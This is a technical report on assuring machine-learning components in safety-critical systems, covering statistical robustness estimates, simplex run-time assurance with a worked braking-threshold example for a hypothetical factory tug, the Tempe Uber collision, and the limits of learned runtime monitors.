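In a worked example, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the network would confidently misclassify about 4 percent of disturbed copies. The method can also estimate a very small failure probability when none of the copies failed, because it extends the curve beyond the highest score in the sample.

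Fewer than 13 percent of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. After it, RoMA returned a result for 82 percent of cases in one experiment and 90 percent in another. Leaving out the remaining cases could bias an average if they include the images on which the network is least stable.

gRoMA extends the method to a whole class of images by averaging the RoMA results for a sample of them and using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images per class and obtained average robustness scores between 99.52 and 99.91 percent. They allowed an error of 5 percentage points, so these scores support only a limit of about 5 percent on the failure probability.

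gRoMA also skips every image that the network misclassifies before any disturbance. The tested network was right on 93.7 percent of ordinary test images, so its scores leave out errors on about 6 percent of them. For the tugs, a person whom the detector missed in the original image would not count as a failure.

### Why a fitted tail is hard to trust

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides a network's input space until it can prove each part safe or unsafe. They used small synthetic networks and five networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system:

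| Network | Exact failure share | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 10.60% | 9.64% |
| Synthetic 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% |
| Synthetic 3 | 50.33% | 50.48% |
| Synthetic 4 | 55.44% | 54.44% |
| Synthetic 5 | 68.20% | 67.94% |
| Synthetic 6 | 95.35% | 95.41% |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | No result after 24 hours | 0.82% to 2.79% |

Levy and Perl cite this comparison as evidence that RoMA is accurate to within 1 percent, and their wording suggests that RoMA matched exact results for ACAS Xu. But Exact Count didn't finish on any of the ACAS Xu networks, so there were no exact results to compare with RoMA's.

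The agreement is good on the synthetic networks, but failures there are so common that counting them among 10,000 random inputs would usually be about as accurate. An error of one percentage point matters little when 10 percent of inputs fail, but it is ten million times larger than a target failure rate of one in a billion.

Small errors in a fitted curve grow quickly in its tail. Suppose the estimated standard deviation is 3 percent too low, which can easily happen with 1,000 samples. The true failure probability is then 10.7 percent where the fitted curve gives 10 percent, but almost three times the fitted value where the curve gives one in a billion.

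The curve may also have the wrong shape. Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 triggers a confident error, while the other scores follow a normal curve that implies an error rate of one in a billion. A sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of missing the confident error. If it does, the scores would probably pass the normality test, and RoMA's estimate would be 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the sample could miss a narrow region of failures and lead to a false certificate.

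Language models' scores sometimes clearly depart from a normal curve. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of BERT, a relatively small language model, on classifying sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normal for 82 percent of sentences with one version and 75 percent with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normal even after the transformation. RoMA still estimated robustness at 94.44 and 93.94 percent, close to the exact values of 94.61 and 93.84 percent. But about 6 percent of the altered sentences failed, so this result is again evidence only about common failures.

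Levy and Perl's certification proposal relies on RoMA and gRoMA to show that a system meets the publicly set limit. Their example is a car's emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide this limit among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They report no measurements for the example and don't explain how to convert gRoMA's probability per disturbed image into a rate per hour.

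If the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they are, and declaring disturbances outside that range uncertified. The certified range could then leave out the conditions in which the brakes are most likely to fail. An authority could still set a public limit, as Levy and Perl propose, but it should require stronger evidence than a fitted tail.

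### Dividing the input space into cells

RoMA's local estimates don't take into account how often each kind of image occurs in operation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine local estimates with the operational profile. They divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They then estimate the chance that an operational input falls in each cell, written Opᵢ, and test random inputs within the cell to estimate its failure probability λᵢ. The overall failure probability is

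p = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

They tried this on three artificial datasets of points in a square:

| Dataset | Cells | Ordinary test error | Cell-based estimate | 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In every case the ordinary test error is higher than the upper limit. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness. Another possible cause is that the method labels cells with no recorded data by a majority vote of the network's own predictions, so if the network is wrong throughout a cell, the cell counts as free of failures. Dong and colleagues concede that relying on this vote is a strong assumption in regions where a network performs very poorly, and suggest paying people to label more data there.

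Images have far too many cells to test them all. For a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile from those numbers, and tested a random selection of small regions around the images. The resulting upper limits include the uncertainty from selecting regions but not errors in the estimated profile or in the local failure probabilities. If the tug team divided each of eight such numbers into ten ranges, it would have 100 million cells, and the fleet would need at least 100,000 years to meet one person in each.

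Considering both the profile and robustness can still reveal a bad trade-off between robustness and detection quality. Dong and colleagues also tested a physical ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Training the vehicle's detector to resist disturbances reduced average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall, despite its greater robustness.

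### From the simulator to the factory

A simulated failure probability can be wrong because the simulator produces situations at unrealistic frequencies or the detector responds differently to simulated images than to real ones. Sinha and colleagues assume the operational distribution is known, and warn that overconfidence could result if the assumed distribution differs from the real one. Dong and colleagues would accept simulation if its realism is justifiable, it covers enough scenarios, and some real-world tests confirm it.

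The tug team could check part of its simulation with a fairly small test. The simulator predicts that the detector misses 5 percent of crouching people, so the team could stage 400 such encounters in the factory and expect about 20 misses. If the detector missed 40, the simulator's estimate of the failure probability would probably be about half the true value.

The team also needs to know how often people crouch. In 30,000 recorded encounters, it would expect about 30 crouching people, but chance alone could make the number 20 or 40. This uncertainty is much larger than the simulation's 6 percent standard error.

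Staged tests can't reveal hazards that nobody thought to simulate, such as the steel sheets or unusual dirt on the lens. The team can use simulation to find and fix known weaknesses, and to support an assessor's prior belief about the detector. It still has to test on a random sample of real encounters to put an upper limit on the rate of unexpected failures.

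## Building a deterministic checkpoint and stating its guarantee

To guarantee that the laser brake will stop the invented tug in time, the designers derive a braking rule from certain conditions and include those conditions in the guarantee.

### The simplex architecture and ASTM F3269

Most such designs descend from the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early form, in which a complex controller with good performance normally runs the system and a simple, well-verified controller takes over when the system gets close to danger. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as having the safety of the simple part and the features of the complex one.

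The standards organisation ASTM International published a standard for unmanned aircraft based on this idea in 2017, numbered F3269, and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody can verify by the usual methods. Four trusted parts surround it:

- The input manager checks that sensor data are valid and consistent before the other trusted parts use them. On the tug, it would reject a laser scan that arrived late.
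- The safety monitor compares the state of the system, or the output of the complex function, with a trigger threshold. On the tug, it compares the laser distance with the braking threshold.
- The switch determines whether the complex function or the fallback controls the system. On the tug, it cuts the drive command and applies the brakes.
- The recovery function is ASTM's name for the fallback, which keeps the system in a safe state. On the tug, this is full braking.

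ASTM distinguishes the trigger threshold from the predefined bounds, which the system must never cross. The threshold lies inside the bounds to leave time for the fallback to work. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if the complex function caused the danger.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the standard, write in their paper *ASTM F3269* that the trusted parts need the same assurance level that the complex function's role would require. A designer therefore still has to do the demanding verification, but on simpler parts.

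Nagarajan and colleagues also explain the coverage rule, under which each operating condition needs both a monitor that can detect trouble and a fallback that can deal with it. If either is missing, the designers have to add it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a 5 percent downhill ramp would reduce the tug's braking by about 0.5 m/s². Unless the designers allow for this in the threshold, they have to keep the tugs off the ramp.

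### The conditional guarantee

A tug 3 metres from a wall and moving at 5 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes states that satisfy the safety rule now from states in which a given controller can keep satisfying it. The safe set contains only the second kind. Its size depends on the fallback, so better brakes make it larger.

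Let A be the set of allowed states, and let S be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the system in A from then on. The guarantee is a short theorem:

*If the system starts in S, and the switch always gives control to the fallback before the system leaves S, the system stays in A whatever the learned component outputs.*

The proof has two cases. While the learned component has control, the system is in S, and every state in S is allowed. When the fallback takes over, the system is still in S, so by the definition of S the fallback keeps it in A.

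Switching in time is the difficult part, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the fallback takes a moment to respond. So at each check, the monitor must consider the worst that the learned component could do before a switch at the next check could take effect. If that could take the system out of S, the monitor must switch immediately.

### The braking threshold for the tug

Suppose the tug travels at a maximum speed v of 5 m/s and its brakes provide a deceleration a of 2.5 m/s². The monitor checks the laser every 0.1 s (c), the brakes respond 0.3 s after a failed check (r), and the measured distance may be wrong by up to 0.2 m (e). The threshold for a stationary object is

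d = v · (r + c) + v² / (2a) + e = 2.0 + 5.0 + 0.2 = 7.2 m

The threshold accounts for the check interval because the tug may cross 7.2 m immediately after a check. If a check shows slightly more than 7.2 m, the true distance is at least 7.0 m. The tug can travel another 2.0 m before the next check takes effect, which leaves the 5.0 m it needs to stop.

A wet floor that reduces braking to 1.5 m/s² raises the threshold to about 10.5 m. If a person walks towards the tug at 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, the designers must add the 3.6 m that the person covers in the 2.4 s before the tug stops. On a wet floor the tug takes longer to stop, so the person covers more ground:

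| Conditions | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Person's movement | Sensor error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, dry, stationary object | 2.0 m | 5.0 m | 0 | 0.2 m | 7.2 m |
| 5 m/s, wet, stationary object | 2.0 m | 8.3 m | 0 | 0.2 m | 10.5 m |
| 5 m/s, dry, approaching person | 2.0 m | 5.0 m | 3.6 m | 0.2 m | 10.8 m |
| 5 m/s, wet, approaching person | 2.0 m | 8.3 m | 5.6 m | 0.2 m | 16.1 m |
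| 3 m/s, wet, approaching person | 1.2 m | 3.0 m | 3.6 m | 0.2 m | 8.0 m |

With the 7.2 m threshold on a wet floor, the tug could hit a stationary object at 3.2 m/s. Slowing the tug to 3 m/s halves the threshold for the worst case in the table. Even then, the checkpoint guarantees only that the tug will have stopped before contact, but the person could still walk into the stopped tug.

The designers might prefer a threshold that shrinks as the tug slows down, but it would have to allow for the tug speeding up during the 0.4 s before the brakes act. At 2 m/s, the formula gives 1.8 m on a dry floor. If the detector wrongly reports a clear path, the driving program may accelerate the tug during that delay. At 1 m/s², the tug would start braking at 2.4 m/s and need 2.2 m. This problem doesn't arise at the top speed if a separate limiter keeps the tug at or below 5 m/s, but the designers then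 have to verify the limiter too.

If somebody steps out from behind a rack 3 metres ahead of a tug travelling at 5 m/s, the tug is immediately outside S and the theorem doesn't apply. A speed limit of 2.8 m/s near blind corners would keep the tug inside S in this case, provided the person then stood still and the floor was dry.

### The five premises

The theorem contains no probabilities, but its conclusion holds in the factory only while all its premises do:

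| Premise | What it means for the tug | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The laser detects every object in the path and measures its distance to within 0.2 m | A glass door, or a load that hangs above the beam |
| Dynamics | The tug never exceeds 5 m/s and can brake at 2.5 m/s² | A wet floor, worn tyres or a heavier cart |
| Timing | Checks run every 0.1 s and the brakes respond within 0.3 s | An overloaded processor |
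| Fallback | The brakes work when needed, and a stopped tug is safe | A hydraulic leak, or a stop in front of a forklift |
| Correct code | The program and its processor carry out the rule as written | A mistake in converting units |

A mathematical proof can show whether the program follows the rule, but the other premises depend largely on measurements of the tug and the factory. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system moves, so the original simplex design may no longer work. How much the checkpoint reduces the tug's overall failure probability depends on how often the premises fail.

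Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, list the evidence that a similar argument for a neural flight controller would need under US military airworthiness rules. The evidence includes a safety rule that the authority has approved, models of the vehicle compared with more detailed simulations, limits on outside disturbances, documented delays and an analysis of corner cases. They add that such an argument covers only hazards that the safety rules address. For example, an argument about a tug's laser brake would not cover injuries from a dropped load.

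### NASA's machine-checked proof

Researchers at NASA used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to verify the simplex design. The model in Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, combines continuous movement with switching between controllers, and its monitor checks the system at least once every τ seconds. Slagel and colleagues proved that the system always stays safe if the designers can establish three things:

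1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's check passes or the fallback can take over safely.
2. Whenever the untrusted controller runs from a safe state, the system stays safe until the next check, and if that check fails, the fallback can take over safely.
3. Once the fallback has taken over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Designers must still prove these three statements for each new system. They can treat the untrusted controller as a black box, although the NASA examples assume limits on its speed that something else must enforce. Slagel and colleagues do not address the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry. Their proof covers the logic of the switch and the modelled movement, so designers still need evidence about sensors, hardware and program code.

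One of their examples is a geofence, a boundary that an aircraft must not cross. The untrusted controller may fly the aircraft anywhere in an inner circle. If a check finds the aircraft outside the circle, the fallback turns it until it faces the centre and then flies it straight there. The ring around the circle must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can cover between checks plus the diameter of its widest turn.

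A hypothetical drone can fly at up to 15 m/s in each of two perpendicular directions, or 21.2 m/s overall. It turns at 0.3 radians per second, and the monitor checks its position every half second. It can travel 10.6 m between checks and its widest turn is 141 m across, so the ring must be at least 152 m wide. The inner circle needs a radius of more than 200 m, because otherwise the drone could turn around the centre without ever facing it. The model leaves out wind, and a steady wind of 5 m/s would move the drone about another 50 m during a half turn.

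In another example, one drone follows another and has to brake before it gets too close. The printed formula for the switching distance can't be right, because it gives a shorter distance when the checks are further apart. With the tug's speed and braking, a stationary vehicle ahead and 0.4 s between checks, the formula gives 4.8 m, but the tug needs 7.0 m. The published proof files may contain the correct formula, since a proof based on the printed one should fail. Designers should derive the distance again before they use it.

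### What a check can enforce

A monitor observes only what has happened so far. It can detect a violation of a rule such as "the tug never exceeds 5 m/s" because the violation occurs at a definite moment. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens.

"The tug eventually delivers its cart" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A monitor can never conclude that the tug has broken this rule, because the tug might still deliver the cart later. Fred Schneider of Cornell University showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only observe a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties.

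Adding a deadline, such as ten minutes for the delivery, turns the rule into a safety property. A monitor can then detect a late delivery, but stopping the tug won't get the cart there. To enforce the deadline, the system needs a fallback that can deliver the cart, and it has to switch to the fallback early enough for the cart to arrive on time.

A tug that never moves satisfies the laser rule, so the owner needs other evidence that the tugs do useful work. Slagel and colleagues prove that every possible run of their model is safe, but only that at least one run returns from the fallback to normal operation. An aircraft could therefore stay under the fallback's control forever without contradicting either result.

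Some rules require information that the monitor doesn't have. "The detector reports every person in the path" is a safety property, but a monitor could check it only with learned perception of its own. "The detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000" describes a rate over many encounters, so a monitor can't establish it by checking a single encounter. Bloomfield and Rushby note that tolerating faults at run time depends on well-defined safety requirements, because without them the system can't recognise an error.

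### Switching to a fallback or correcting the output

The laser brake does not change the driving command until it takes over completely. Such a switch is relatively easy to verify, but it can cause abrupt movements. If the brake releases as soon as the distance exceeds the threshold, the tug may also alternate rapidly between driving and braking, which engineers call chattering. A common remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the system meets a separate release condition, such as a clear path for two seconds.

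The alternative is a filter that changes an unsafe command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues explain how to build one from a barrier function, a quantity h that is zero or positive throughout the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. It outputs whichever command within that limit is closest to the learned controller's.

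For the tug, let h be the distance D to an obstacle minus the distance needed to stop:

h = D − v² / (2a)

Suppose the designers allow h to fall by at most h metres per second. A short calculation then gives the highest acceleration u that the filter may pass:

u ≤ a · (h / v − 1)

When the tug is travelling at 5 m/s and is 15 m from the obstacle, h is 10 m and the acceleration limit is 2.5 m/s². This is more than the motor can deliver, so the filter changes nothing. At the same speed, the tug may keep its speed but not accelerate at 10 m, must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more at 7 m, and needs full braking at 5 m. A real filter would also have to allow for the delays and the sensor error.

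The designers can choose how early the filter intervenes. If they let h fall twice as fast, the tug at 7 m needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s², but it will have to brake harder later. A filter built this way usually gives smoother movement than a switch but requires more computation. It also needs a command that satisfies all its limits at once. If a forklift is closing in from behind while a person stands ahead, there may be no command that satisfies the limits for both. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore ask for a mathematical analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all the limits together.

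In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, researchers call a similar check a shield. A shield uses a model of the surroundings to block any action after which it could no longer guarantee safety. For a tug on a simple grid, it would block "forward" if a person could step into the next square. Developers can use a shield during training as well as in service, but software trained with one may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so removing the shield afterwards could be dangerous.

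### Answers that come with a certificate

The laser check evaluates the tug's next action but doesn't establish whether the detector's answer was right. For some tasks, a conventional program can check the answer itself, even if it couldn't have found the answer efficiently.

Suppose, for example, that an untrusted program sorts a list of numbers. A checker can test whether each number in the output is at least as large as the one before and whether the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. If either test fails, a slower, verified program sorts the input instead. If the checker and the slower program are correct, the final list is always correctly sorted, however unreliable the first program is.

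For harder problems, the untrusted program can supply a certificate, which is extra information that makes its answer easy to check. A program that searches for a solution to a set of logical conditions can return the solution, and the checker tests it against each condition. If its answer is that no solution exists, the program can return a proof for the checker to verify step by step. The checker establishes only what the certificate covers. For instance, a list of aisles can show that a tug's route reaches its destination, but not that the route is the shortest.

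A planned manoeuvre can also serve as a certificate. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified program, even a neural network, proposes a fallback path. A trusted monitor simulates the path and accepts it only if the vehicle stays safe throughout and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. If the program fails to propose an acceptable new path, the vehicle follows the last accepted one. The guarantee then depends on the simulation's accuracy, not on the program that proposed the path.

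The tug detector's most important output, "nobody is in the path", has no comparable certificate, because to verify it a checker would have to search the image for people itself.

### A neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground

Boeing developed an experimental system in which a neural network uses camera images to find the centreline of a runway. In flight-simulator tests, Fremont and colleagues automatically found conditions that made the aircraft deviate significantly from the centreline (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, 2020).

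The aerospace company Collins built a checkpoint for this kind of network, based on the 2017 edition of F3269. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three conventional monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline using GPS, image processing or inertial sensors. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence, and a separate program then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This reduces unnecessary stops on the runway, which are themselves risky.

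To provoke failures, the developers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the runs that Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The runs show that the design can handle a badly trained network, but they are too few to show how often the design would fail.

The three monitors also depend on one another. The image processing periodically corrects the position that the GPS monitor uses, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the image processing mistakes a crack or a painted edge for the centreline, the error could spread to all three.

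Cofer asks whether designers can always find monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. The aircraft can use GPS in place of the camera, but not every system has such a substitute. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* instead derives the conditions that a taxiing network's outputs must meet for the whole system to be safe. A monitor can then check those conditions at run time.

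### False alarms

The clearest practical success of this architecture is a system that overrides human pilots. The US Air Force's F-16s have had automatic ground-collision avoidance since 2014. The system continuously predicts the path that a recovery manoeuvre would follow and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

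The system's requirements ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Each exception prevents a dangerous or unwanted manoeuvre but also leaves a situation in which the system won't prevent a crash.

The designers took false alarms seriously because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot said a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to do so. In 1995, researchers looked for an acceptable moment for the manoeuvre by asking test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover.

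The tug has the same conflict between safety and nuisance. A threshold of 16.1 m would protect an approaching person when the tug is at full speed on a wet floor, but the tug would also brake for every pallet within that distance. The owner would soon want a shorter threshold. Limiting the tug to 3 m/s is probably better, because it would protect an approaching person on a wet floor with half the threshold.

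Sensor errors cause false alarms too. Suppose the laser reports an object that isn't there in one check out of a million. At ten checks a second, each tug would stop unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. The designers could require two detections in a row, which would nearly eliminate these stops if the errors were independent. But waiting for the second detection takes 0.1 s, so the threshold rises by half a metre to 7.7 m. Requiring two detections would also do little to prevent stops caused by dust that stays in front of the laser for several seconds.

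### Unsafe fallbacks

A fallback can create hazards. Braking at 2.5 m/s² might tip an unstable load, and a tug that stops in a fire door could block an escape route. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many of the worst recent failures involved unforeseen interactions between components that each worked as specified. For example, if a forklift follows the tug too closely, a correct emergency stop could cause a crash. The designers therefore have to analyse the fallback as carefully as the failure it is meant to prevent.

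An aircraft can't use stopping as its fallback. The German Aerospace Center's design for a low-altitude cargo drone ends the flight if the drone violates its geofence. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that this keeps the drone from flying over populated areas. The fallback sacrifices the drone to protect people on the ground, so it would be unacceptable for an aircraft carrying passengers.

If a system has several fallbacks, its designers also have to decide which one takes priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first might avoid the ground by crossing the geofence. A single fallback that considers both dangers could find a better manoeuvre, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

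## Monitors that are themselves learned or statistical

Unlike the laser brake, many checks need information that only learned perception can supply. For example, a program can easily enforce "stay at least one metre from any pedestrian" once it knows where the pedestrians are, but finding them requires learned perception.

### Guards that depend on learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the information a guard needs into a local model and a domain model. The local model describes the immediate surroundings, such as the positions of the road, cars and pedestrians. The domain model describes how these things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. Engineers can usually write down the domain model and verify it. In a self-driving car, however, neural networks build the local model from sensor data, so a guard may apply a correct rule to an incorrect local model.

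A system is assuredly guarded, in their terms, if conventionally assured guards protect it without using machine learning for perception or action. Examples are a drone that ordinary navigation equipment keeps inside a geofence and the hypothetical tug with its laser brake. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard itself depends on machine learning, usually for perception. For example, a self-driving car's guard may check each manoeuvre against the car's own list of detected pedestrians, in which case it cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

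Designers can sometimes avoid the need for a learned monitor by changing the system's task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track, where it doesn't need to recognise other road users. On a shared road, conventional emergency braking is potentially assurable, but it acts late and abruptly and deals mainly with collisions ahead, whereas one US study sorted car accidents into 37 categories. A guard with learned perception could act earlier and more smoothly, but nobody yet knows how to assure it to the same standard.

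### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
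| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

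The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software finally predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limit of 7 m/s², so the software only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car had been about 48 metres away, and steady braking at a little over 4 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

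The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted an emergency braking system with its own radar and camera, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations and assume ideal sensors, but they suggest that a simpler guard that sensed the road independently could have helped.

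### What learned monitors measure

Engineers who can't build an assured guard often add a monitor that looks for signs of trouble in the learned component. The monitor usually can't compare the component's output with the right answer, because the right answer is often unavailable at run time, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, note in a review of 136 publications. It has to measure something that tends to accompany errors. For the tug, the main options would be:

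| Monitor | What it measures | Example for the tug |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain check | Whether conditions are within the stated limits | A light meter shows that the aisle is too dark |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | How far the input differs from the training data | The image is much hazier than any training image |
| Confidence threshold | The score the network gives its own answer | The detector gives a shape a 40 percent score for "person" |
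| Uncertainty estimate | How much the answer varies between networks, or between runs of one network with parts switched off at random | Three of five networks report a person |
| Internal-activation check | Whether values inside the network resemble those that accompanied correct answers | The values lie outside their usual ranges |
| Consistency check | Whether successive answers fit together | A person disappears between two frames |

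An operating-domain check can be a conventional program with fixed rules and still depend on a learned component for its input. The National Academies report gives the example of a driver-assistance system that is allowed to operate only on motorways, by day and in good weather. If the check uses a learned vision system to detect fog, that system's errors can let driver assistance operate in conditions it wasn't designed for.

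The other monitors mostly learn from data what is normal, but an abnormal input doesn't always lead to an error. The detector may handle a hazy image correctly and miss a person in an ordinary one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs from those that look for signs of error in the network's internal values or outputs. It notes that much of the literature uses "out-of-distribution detection" for both. Confidence scores have a different weakness, because neural networks are often very confident when they are wrong.

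Some learned monitors come with a mathematical guarantee. The monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a system will break a safety rule within the next few steps. The method uses simulated runs to learn a range for the probability of each change of state, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any values within those ranges allow. Skurka and colleagues prove that the reported risk is never lower than the risk an ideal monitor would report from the same observations, provided the model has the right states and the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges.

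Suppose such a monitor has learned that there is a 2 to 6 percent chance that a person at the edge of an aisle steps out within a second. It uses 6 percent if that value gives the highest risk. If the chance rises to 15 percent at the end of a shift, the monitor may understate the risk, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They began with 12,212 synthetic training images, removed the 36 percent that fell outside the stated operating conditions, and trained a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 on 6,410 of the rest. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, drew a box that didn't match it closely enough, or reported a runway that wasn't there.

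The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against fixed limits. The second measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training set. The third recorded values from near the network's output for correct detections, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. It rejected any detection whose values fell outside all the boxes.

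Without a monitor, the network made errors on 20.2 percent of the images. Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images, which the table converts into the share of errors that each monitor caught and the share of correctly handled images that it rejected:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
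| Internal values | 20% | 8% |
| Operating conditions and internal values | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The first two monitors did little better than chance at finding errors, rejecting only a slightly larger share of the images the network got wrong than of those it got right. The first, however, is meant to reject images outside the operating conditions even when the network handles them correctly. The monitor of internal values was clearly better than chance but missed four errors out of five. With all three in use, the error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20 to 18 percent.

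The monitors' combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other, but three monitors that rejected images independently at random would show much the same pattern.

A second experiment added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the test images. With the mildest noise, the image-property monitor let no errors through, but only because it rejected 99.8 percent of all images. With medium frosted blur, the network made errors on 39 percent of images, but the same monitor rejected about as many images as it had without the blur and caught only 16 percent of the errors. With the strongest noise, the network made errors on 82 percent of images, and the internal-value monitor caught only 6 percent of them.

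Dario and colleagues chose a simple image-property monitor to illustrate the idea, and better ones exist. But they conclude that monitors of all three kinds still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

### Changes that the network never learned to represent

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare a network's internal values for a new image with those for known objects. The comparison works only if the new object produces different values. The National Academies report calls deep networks "lazy" because they learn only the features that their training task requires. If a new object differs from the known ones only in features the network did not learn, the network may represent it as something familiar.

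Suppose the tug detector has learned to distinguish people from pallets by their heads and legs. A person crouching under a tarpaulin shows neither, so the detector's internal values may be the same as for a covered pallet. If so, the detector reports no person, and a monitor that uses those values raises no alarm.

A related explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that these methods recognise new objects by the absence of familiar features rather than by detecting new ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that such methods consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network doesn't capture well. Its proposed method reduces these misses by also looking for parts of the input that the known features can't explain.

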